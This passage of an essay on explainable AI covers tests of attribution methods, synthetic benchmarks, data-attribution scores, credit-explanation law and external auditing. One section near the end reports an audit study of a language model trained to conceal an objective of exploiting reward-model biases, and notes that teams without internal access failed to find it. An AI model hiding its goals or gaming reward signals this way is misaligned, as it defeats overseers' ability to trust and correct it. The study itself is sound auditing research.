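Removing x₂ always lowers accuracy, even after retraining, because no model can cancel the noise without it. This is true although x₂ is independent of the target. Suppose the data also includes a feature x₃, a rougher measurement of x₁. It is associated with the target, but the best model doesn't need it, so removing it doesn't lower that model's accuracy. A method that highlights x₂ would therefore do better on these tests than one that highlights x₃.

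Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to judge. In the four-example model, for instance, replacing x₂ with 0 lowers the score for (0, 1) from 1 to 0, while replacing x₁ with 0 changes nothing. This agrees with the marginal shares of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but those shares come from the same replacements, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Remove-and-retrain ranks x₁ above x₂ instead, because the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 without x₁ and only to 0.25 without x₂.

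Different tests of this kind rank the same methods differently on real networks too. Haufe and colleagues note that developers could therefore pick the test that makes their own method look best.

Removal is still a reasonable test for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. For that purpose, x₂ should count as important.

### Randomising the model

A saliency map shows the attributions of an image's pixels as a second image. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks on such maps. The first is to replace the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the maps before and after. The second is to train a new network on the same images with shuffled targets and compare its maps with the original network's. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned.

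The plain gradient passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Many people had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object clearly.

Later work has made the checks look less decisive, whether a method passes or fails. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that a map may stay the same because of the task rather than the method. In the four-example model, if we swap the targets of A and D and retrain, the weights change from (1, 1) to (0, −1), and the label of (0, 1) changes to −1. With a baseline of zero, the shares of x₁ and x₂ for that input change from 0 and 1 to 0 and −1. Many saliency maps show only absolute values, which are the same for both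 models. The method would then seem to have failed, although its shares are exactly right both times. The share of x₁ can't change because x₁ is at its baseline. For the same reason, the black background of a handwritten digit gets no credit from any network if the baseline is black.

The parameter-randomisation check tests whether a method's attribution maps change when the network's parameters are randomised. An incorrect method can pass it. For example, a faulty program that gave each feature its neighbour's attribution would respond to randomised parameters as strongly as a correct one. Alexander Binder and co-workers showed in 2023 that uninformative maps easily score well on the check. They also found that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour, because units with large activations still tend to contribute strongly to the output. A good method's maps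 should therefore change only partly when those layers are randomised.

The suspicion about edges has held up better than the passing test results. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which attribution methods favoured visually striking parts of an image, whether those parts were related to the target, unrelated to it, or absent from the training data.

### Planting the answer

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features carry information about the target. Haufe's group in Berlin has built benchmarks this way from images, brain scans and text.

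The image benchmark, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, each a mixture of noise and one or two four-block shapes like those in the game Tetris. Gjølbye and colleagues describe three tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- In the XOR task, every picture contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether their signs match.
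- In the third task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.

The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed so that nearby pixels have similar noise. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise on top of a shape.

The ground truth is the set of pixels that the shapes cover. In the linear task, it includes both the T's place and the L's place in every picture, since the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. In the XOR task, no single pixel is associated with the target, so counting the shapes' pixels as important goes beyond the statistical association property.

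Two measures compare an attribution map with the ground truth. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to move all the importance onto the correct pixels, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance in the image. The importance mass error is the share of the importance that falls outside the correct pixels. It doesn't penalise a map for leaving out correct pixels, because a network may need only some of them.

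PatternLocal usually did best on these images, except in the earlier case where edge detectors matched or beat it. The clearest evidence that suppressors cause the errors comes from a version of the XOR task. Gjølbye and colleagues gradually changed the noise from independent to correlated while keeping its amount fixed, and every method except PatternLocal got worse. However, they tuned each method's settings against the ground truth, which nobody can do with real data. PatternLocal had four such settings, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none.

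The brain-scan benchmark adds artificial lesions to slices from scans of 1,007 healthy young adults. Each slice gets three to five lesions, either all compact or all irregular, and the network classifies the slice by lesion type. The ground truth for an explanation is the set of lesion pixels. In the table, lower values are better, and the last two columns include only attributions above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

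| Method | Distance, all | Importance outside lesions, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

When all attributions were counted, Integrated Gradients did best and PatternLocal did worse than the edge detector. When only the strongest were counted, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients still put more of its importance inside the lesions on average, with large differences between slices. Gjølbye and colleagues think counting only the strongest attributions is more realistic because people look only at the brightest regions. That is plausible, but their claim that PatternLocal consistently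 outperforms other methods on both benchmarks is too strong.

The choice of ground truth is also debatable. The classes differ only in the outline of the lesions, and healthy tissue just outside the edge of a lesion shows that outline just as well as lesion tissue just inside it does. If the missing T counts, this healthy tissue should count for the same reason.

The text benchmark has a network classify the gender of sentences that each appear in a male and a female form. The ground truth is the words that differ between the two forms. All other words are equally common in both classes, so they carry no information about the target by themselves. But a language model may have learned from earlier training to associate "nurse" with women and may use that word in its score. An explanation that highlighted "nurse" would then count as wrong even if it correctly described the model. Wilming and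 co-workers used the benchmark to study this sort of bias, and found that attributions improved as they retrained more of the language model's layers.

In all three benchmarks, the ground truth is a fact about the data. A network with high accuracy probably uses some of the planted features, but it may also use something else. Haufe and colleagues accept that such tests can only partly validate a method, because no artificial dataset covers every realistic situation. They think the benchmarks are most useful for finding counterexamples to claims about a method.

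### Retraining as a test of data attribution

Data attribution has an advantage here, because people can change the training data, retrain the network and compare the result with the prediction. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which came into use with TRAK in 2023. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) set out its definition in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For one input:

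1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the attributions of its examples. The sum is the method's prediction.
3. Train several networks on each subset, with different random choices, and average their outputs for the input.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by average output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The score is the average of this correlation over many inputs. It is 1 for perfect rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

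The four-example model's training set has six subsets of two examples. For each subset, the table compares the actual score of (0, 1) after training on that subset with the predictions from Data Shapley and from similarity. Tied subsets each get the average of their ranks.

| Subset | Actual score | Rank | Data Shapley | Rank | Similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | −0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
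| A, B | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A, C | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 |
| B, D | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A, D | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |

The correlation is 0.77 for Data Shapley, the highest possible for any list of four attributions, and 0 for similarity. The predictions for the pair B, C and the pair A, D always add up to the same total, so a list that puts one pair below average has to put the other equally far above it. The actual scores don't follow this pattern, because either A or D alone is enough. With subsets of three examples, the actual score is always 1, so there would be nothing to rank.

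For real networks, the score also depends on how carefully someone measures it. Chance differences between training runs blur the actual outputs. If λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of networks trained on each subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for a small network on CIFAR-10, so even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one network per subset and 0.77 with five. They train at least two networks per subset, estimate λ from the differences between them, and use it to undo the reduction. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets, which averaging over thousands of inputs doesn't remove. With that correction, 32 subsets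 gave as accurate an estimate as 96 did without it.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Bergson*, a paper describing a software library for data attribution. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | exact derivative through the whole training run | 0.98 |
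| SOURCE | approximate derivative, with the run divided into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | influence function at the final model, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The order matches how closely each method follows the training run. The numbers are hard to compare with those from other studies. For example, Vary and colleagues report 0.46 for EK-FAC with the same language model and similar text, but they averaged attributions from ten trained models, used subsets of half the data and trained five networks on each subset.

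Scores also depend on how much data one removes. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data instead of 1%, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78, though it hardly changed on a small language model. These scores are for single training runs with their random choices fixed, whereas the standard definition averages over runs.

A method can do well on this score even when its estimates of influence are poor. Chen and colleagues tried approximations to MAGIC that need less computation, using 100 passes. One scored 0.45 with a relative error of 0.78 in the influences, while another scored 0.34 with an error of only 0.16. Images with large influences dominate the error, while the score counts every image equally. Someone who wants to predict the effect of removals on each image would prefer the first approximation, and someone who wants the most influential examples overall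 might prefer the second.

Retraining a large model hundreds of times takes too much computation, so researchers also use tests that need less. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on text about hazardous biology, then removed the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) that MAGIC had ranked as most helpful to the model's answers on a biosecurity test. When they retrained the model without those tokens, its loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random. This is good evidence about the top of the ranking, but the experiment didn't test the rest.

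Their library also includes a test with planted facts, which checks whether a method finds the training texts that logically entail an answer. The test assumes that the examples responsible for an answer look like reasons for it. This assumption does not hold for the student network that learned to classify digits from images of noise, and a method that correctly identified those images as responsible would fail a test of this kind.

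### What a proof can settle

If the explanation is a set of features said to be sufficient for the label, a verifier can replace these tests by proving that the set is sufficient or finding a counterexample. The result does not depend on the choice of measure or sample.

A verifier's proof depends on how the verifier describes the network. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding in a computer's arithmetic can change an input's label even when a verifier has proved that the label can't change. The verifier had treated the network's numbers as exact.

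A proof also can't show that a guarantee is what the person asking needs. Suppose a loan applicant's age and length of residence guarantee that the network refuses her, and her debt and income also guarantee it. Both claims may have correct proofs, but only the second is about things she might be able to change.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state such requirements formally before they design a method. They concede that nobody can readily prove that the formal statement captures what people wanted. Checking this depends entirely on human judgment, and they suggest that experts from different fields work towards a consensus on the statement.

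### Which disputes the tests can decide

Applied to (0, 1), the tests favour different answers:

| Test | Answer it favours | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a feature with zero | x₂ | zero stands for absence, and the question is about this model |
| Remove a feature and retrain | x₁ ahead of x₂ | the question is about what any model could learn from the data |
| Planted ground truth | x₁ | only features that carry information about the target matter |
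| Verifier | x₁ and x₂ together | an explanation must guarantee the label throughout the domain |
| Linear datamodeling score | high values for A and D | influence means the effect of leaving examples out and retraining |

Janzing could cite the first test as support for giving x₂ full credit, and Haufe could cite the third as support for giving it none. Neither result should persuade the other side, because each test is based on the view it seems to support.

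The tests are more useful for choosing between methods that estimate the same quantity. If both MAGIC and EK-FAC are meant to predict the effect of removing data from a particular training run, MAGIC's much higher score is a good reason to prefer it. Similarly, a proof can show that a supposedly sufficient feature set isn't sufficient, and even the set's defenders would have to accept that.

Randomisation isn't in the table because it doesn't favour any particular answer. It can only rule out methods whose output doesn't depend on the trained model. It is useful alongside planted ground truth, on which an edge detector sometimes does well without using the network, because randomising the parameters would rule out the edge detector. It would also rule out cc-Shapley, which explains the target and never uses the model, so using even this check assumes that the question is about the model.

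## What trust and auditing need from a definition

The definition of an explanation usually comes from a bank, a software package or a law, rather than from the people who rely on the explanation. An answer that is correct under that definition can still lead them to a bad decision.

### Four people with different questions

The refused loan applicant from an earlier section has the input (0, 1), where x₁ is her debt (0 is average) and x₂ is her sex. The bank refuses anyone with a positive score. If it sends her the feature shares with a baseline of zero, which are 0 for debt and 1 for sex, she may conclude that paying off debt would be pointless. But the bank would approve her if she paid off enough to lower x₁ by more than 1. She needs a counterfactual explanation limited to things she can change.

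Even a counterfactual can mislead her if she takes it as financial advice. Haufe and colleagues compare such advice to treating a symptom, which may change a model's output without affecting the underlying illness. The advice may also go out of date, because it describes one trained model, and the bank may have retrained it by the time she has paid off the debt.

A regulator checking how the bank treats men and women has at least two questions:

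- Would anyone's label change if only their sex changed? Yes. For the two applicants with average debt, A and D, sex decides the label.
- Does the bank refuse one sex more often? Among the four examples, no. It refuses one of the two applicants of each sex.

A feature attribution answers neither question, because sex can get a high share whether the network exploits it or corrects for it. Accurate explanations of individual decisions can also mislead the regulator. B's debt guarantees refusal and C's guarantees approval, so if she checked only those two files, the explanations would never mention sex. To answer the first question, she has to check whether changing sex alone can flip the label for any input, which a verifier can do for a small network. She can answer the second question from a record of decisions, without any explanation.

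Developers often want to find shortcuts, which are patterns that work in the training data but not elsewhere. Haufe and colleagues mention a study in which Sebastian Lapuschkin and co-workers examined an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. Attribution maps highlighted the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the label changed to "horse".

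The edit was the stronger evidence. Haufe and colleagues point out that lighting or weather can be a suppressor in photographs, so a map that highlights a dark sky doesn't show whether the network treats darkness as a sign of the class or corrects for it. Removing a shortcut should help the network on new data, but removing a suppressor would hurt it. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues also found that attribution maps did little to help developers discover shortcuts they didn't already suspect.

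If the fault is a mislabelled training example, the developer needs an answer in terms of training data. Finding such errors is one of the uses that Zhang and colleagues list for data attribution. Suppose someone recorded A's target as −1 by mistake. Training then ends at the weights (0.5, 0), and (0, 1) scores exactly 0, on the boundary between the labels. With a baseline of zero, both features get a share of 0, which tells the developer nothing. Leave-one-out influence is much more helpful:

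| Example removed | Score of (0, 1) after retraining |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| D | −1 |

The developer now knows that A and D have opposing effects. The developer can't tell from the model which of them is wrong, but has only two records to check. Leave-one-out influence was zero for every example when the targets were correct, but it works here because the error has put A and D in conflict.

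The fourth person contributed A to the original, correctly recorded dataset, and wants to know whether her data shaped the refusal of (0, 1). Under leave-one-out influence, it made no difference. The bank could truthfully tell D's contributor the same, although the applicant would have been approved if both had withheld their data and training had started from zero. That answer is right if A's contributor wants to know what deleting her record alone would achieve, but a definition that considers groups of examples, such as Data Shapley, suits her better if she wants payment for her record's part in the result.

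She might only want to know whether the bank had her data at all, which is a question about the dataset and not about influence. Searching for training examples similar to the input can't answer either question unless the search covers exactly the data used in training.

### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement. The leading case on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

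A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the firm behind the assessment said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The firm had to explain the calculation even if it was complex. The Court added that an Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

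This excludes some of the answers from earlier sections. A pleasing falsehood fails because the firm never applied it, and a full record of a network's arithmetic fails because hardly anyone could follow it. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment doesn't specify a distance, a baseline or a domain. For (0, 1), "your debt would have had to be lower" and "you would have had to be of the other sex" both describe how different data would have changed the result.

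An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a fuller disclosure, in which the firm would give the woman her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The firm would also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice didn't make these disclosures a general requirement. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

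The EU AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output, so it mainly benefits the bank rather than the applicant. Article 86 lets people adversely affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on. Unlike the GDPR provision, this right also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

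The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those classed that way because they are part of regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the earlier date.

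Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so it seems to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect yet. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every bank that is using a credit model today until it significantly redesigns the model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

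### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who barely passed. Both methods are feature attributions with an average as the baseline. If the total score is a sum of separate points for each factor, the first method ranks the factors by their marginal Shapley values.

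The two methods can give different reasons. In the four-example model, x₂ now stands for recent applications for credit, because an American lender may not score sex. A higher score counts against the applicant, so the reasons are the features that raise the score furthest above the average. C and D, the only approved applicants, both score −1 and serve as those who just passed.

| Comparison group | Average x₁ and x₂ | How far x₁ and x₂ raise the score of (0, 1) | Reasons in the letter |
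|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | recent applications |
| Approved applicants | −1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | debt and recent applications |

Both letters would comply. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. It was written with scorecards in mind, which give each factor its own points, and doesn't explain how to find a factor's points in a network whose features interact.

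Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a letter can give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short. The applicant may learn the main reasons and still not know what change would have gotten the loan approved. The European court thought that telling the applicant about such a change might be a good enough explanation.

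The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it.

### What financial supervisors expect

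Supervisors also have to decide whether banks and insurers understand their own models. Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and two colleagues discuss explainability in a September 2025 paper published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They warn that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and that there are no generally accepted measures of whether an explanation is adequate. They suggest that supervisors could allow a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, managing the risks could include a minimum for the model's figure.

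In an August 2025 opinion, the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, similarly said that it expects insurers to be able to explain their systems' outcomes in a way that suits the recipient. As with the audience-relative definitions, an inaccurate explanation could meet this standard unless someone checks accuracy separately.

None of these laws or supervisory papers formally defines a correct explanation. The commentary on Regulation B comes closest, but it lets the lender choose between baselines. Some flexibility is sensible, since a single formula couldn't suit both a scorecard and a language model. However, it also means that two lenders can follow the same rule and send the same applicant different reasons, and a lender that picks the method after seeing the results has some control over which reasons it gives.

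### Checking explanations from outside

The woman in the Austrian case could tell that something was wrong because the explanation conflicted with the result. A false explanation that fits the result is much harder to detect. In 2024, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg studied whether people could detect such explanations by comparing what they were told.

In one auditing framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that the model supposedly follows there, such as "applicants with this much debt and this little income are refused". Each customer receives a label and an explanation. An auditor collects them all and, for each explanation, checks whether the other customers in its region got the labels that the rule predicts. The auditor can't look inside the model or choose its inputs, and sees only the customers who apply.

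An explanation can be checked only if enough other customers fall in its region. Let Λ be the share of the population covered by the smallest region. Among n customers, about nΛ fall in that region. An explanation meant to be only approximately right can have a few exceptions, so the auditor needs several customers in the same region to check it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a simple auditor can succeed with on the order of 1/Λ customers, times factors that depend on how much error it tolerates. They also prove that when the tolerated error is small, no auditor can succeed with far fewer.

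This becomes a serious problem with many features. Suppose the features are independent and each region covers half the range of every feature. With 10 features, Λ is 1/1,024, so an auditor needs thousands of customers. With 30 features, Λ is about one in a billion, and no bank has enough customers. Explanations with larger regions are easier to check, but a complicated model is less likely to follow a simple rule throughout a large region.

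The result depends on the auditor's limited access. If the auditor can submit its own inputs, it can draw them all from one region. An explanation that is wrong for 5% of the region has a 95% chance of failing on at least one of 59 random inputs from it, however many features there are. The auditor still has to choose realistic inputs, and the provider must not be able to treat them differently from real customers' inputs.

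Truthful explanations can also make an audit easier. Chhavi Yadav, Michal Moshkovitz and Kamalika Chaudhuri showed in 2022 that counterfactuals are especially useful for testing whether a model is sensitive to a feature. In a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary runs in the direction of the weights. If the features can vary continuously, the boundary point nearest to (0, 1) is (−0.5, 0.5). Both features change by the same amount, so their weights are equal, and a single counterfactual is enough to show that the model uses x₂.

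For more complicated models, truthfulness isn't enough. Günther, von Luxburg and colleagues argued in 2025 that an explanation is informative only if it narrows down which models could have produced it. By this standard, an auditor learns nothing from gradients and counterfactuals if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can match them at every point the auditor has seen and behave differently everywhere else. To learn something, the auditor has to know what kind of model it is or get explanations that apply to whole regions of inputs.

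Cryptography can make a provider easier to trust. In 2025, Yadav and co-workers built a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that it computed a LIME explanation from that model, without revealing the model. This would stop a provider from inventing explanations or computing them from a different model. The proof doesn't show that LIME was the right method, so the auditor and the provider first have to agree on a definition of explanation.

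An authority with legal powers can avoid most of these difficulties by demanding to see the model. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can order operators to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can fine them for misleading information. But these powers cover only the systems it supervises, mainly those built by the same company as the general-purpose model they use and those in very large online platforms and search engines. Access to an ordinary credit model is up to national authorities and courts.

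### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

An exercise at Anthropic in 2025 shows how much access can matter. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, which was to get high ratings from reward models. These are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Training documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited some that they had held back, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just separate habits.

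Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model:

| Teams | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | the model's parameters and its training data | all three |
| One | only the ability to send prompts and read answers | no |

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which split them into patterns people can often name.

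The exercise also shows why the definition of an explanation matters to an auditor. If someone asks why the model put chocolate in a savoury dish, a feature attribution can only point to words in the request. A better answer is that the model was trained on text saying that reward models rate chocolate highly, and that it had learned to seek high ratings. This answer draws on both the training examples and the model's internal computation, and it explains many other outputs too.

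The result suggests that access matters, but the evidence is limited. Only one team lacked access, and the other three had both the parameters and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The training documents also discussed the biases openly, so anyone who searched for the right words could find them. A model that acquired an objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

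Anthropic later built an automated agent to play the same game. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many investigations.

### Whether explanations help people rely on a model

Most people who see an explanation are deciding whether to accept one label, not auditing the model. Haufe and colleagues quote an example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a model predicts flu and highlights the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence. The doctor is then supposed to be able to decide whether to trust the prediction. Relying on a model appropriately means accepting its correct labels and rejecting its wrong ones, so an explanation helps only if it makes people better at telling them apart.

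Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were maps that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

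| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Yet the maps for these models highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which was a clue to the bias. About two thirds of the clinicians said they hadn't known that such models could be systematically biased, so many may not have been looking for a clue.

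Simpler models don't necessarily solve the problem. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported on experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it more when doing so would have helped, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a serious mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers think the extra information may have distracted them.

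A language model's explanation of its answer is usually more text from the same model. In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions and a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contained an inconsistency.

Some explanations help people reject wrong advice. In five studies reported by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a program. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze alone. When checking remained difficult, participants tended not to do it.

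Also in 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued from results like these that explanations rarely improve decisions because they rarely let people verify the answer. This may be why so many of the definitions in earlier sections are of limited use for deciding whether to trust a single label. A correct account of how the model computed the label often doesn't show whether the label is right. It may even lead people to distrust a good prediction if it highlights a suppressor, such as age in Haufe and colleagues' example, where the model uses age only to adjust blood pressure readings.

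For deciding whether to trust an answer, an explanation of the fact can be more useful than an explanation of the model. Suppose a model's answer is that the drive from Addis Ababa to Dessie takes eight hours, and the explanation is the distance divided by the average speed. Anyone can check that arithmetic, whether or not the model did the division. But an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether the model had memorised the answer.
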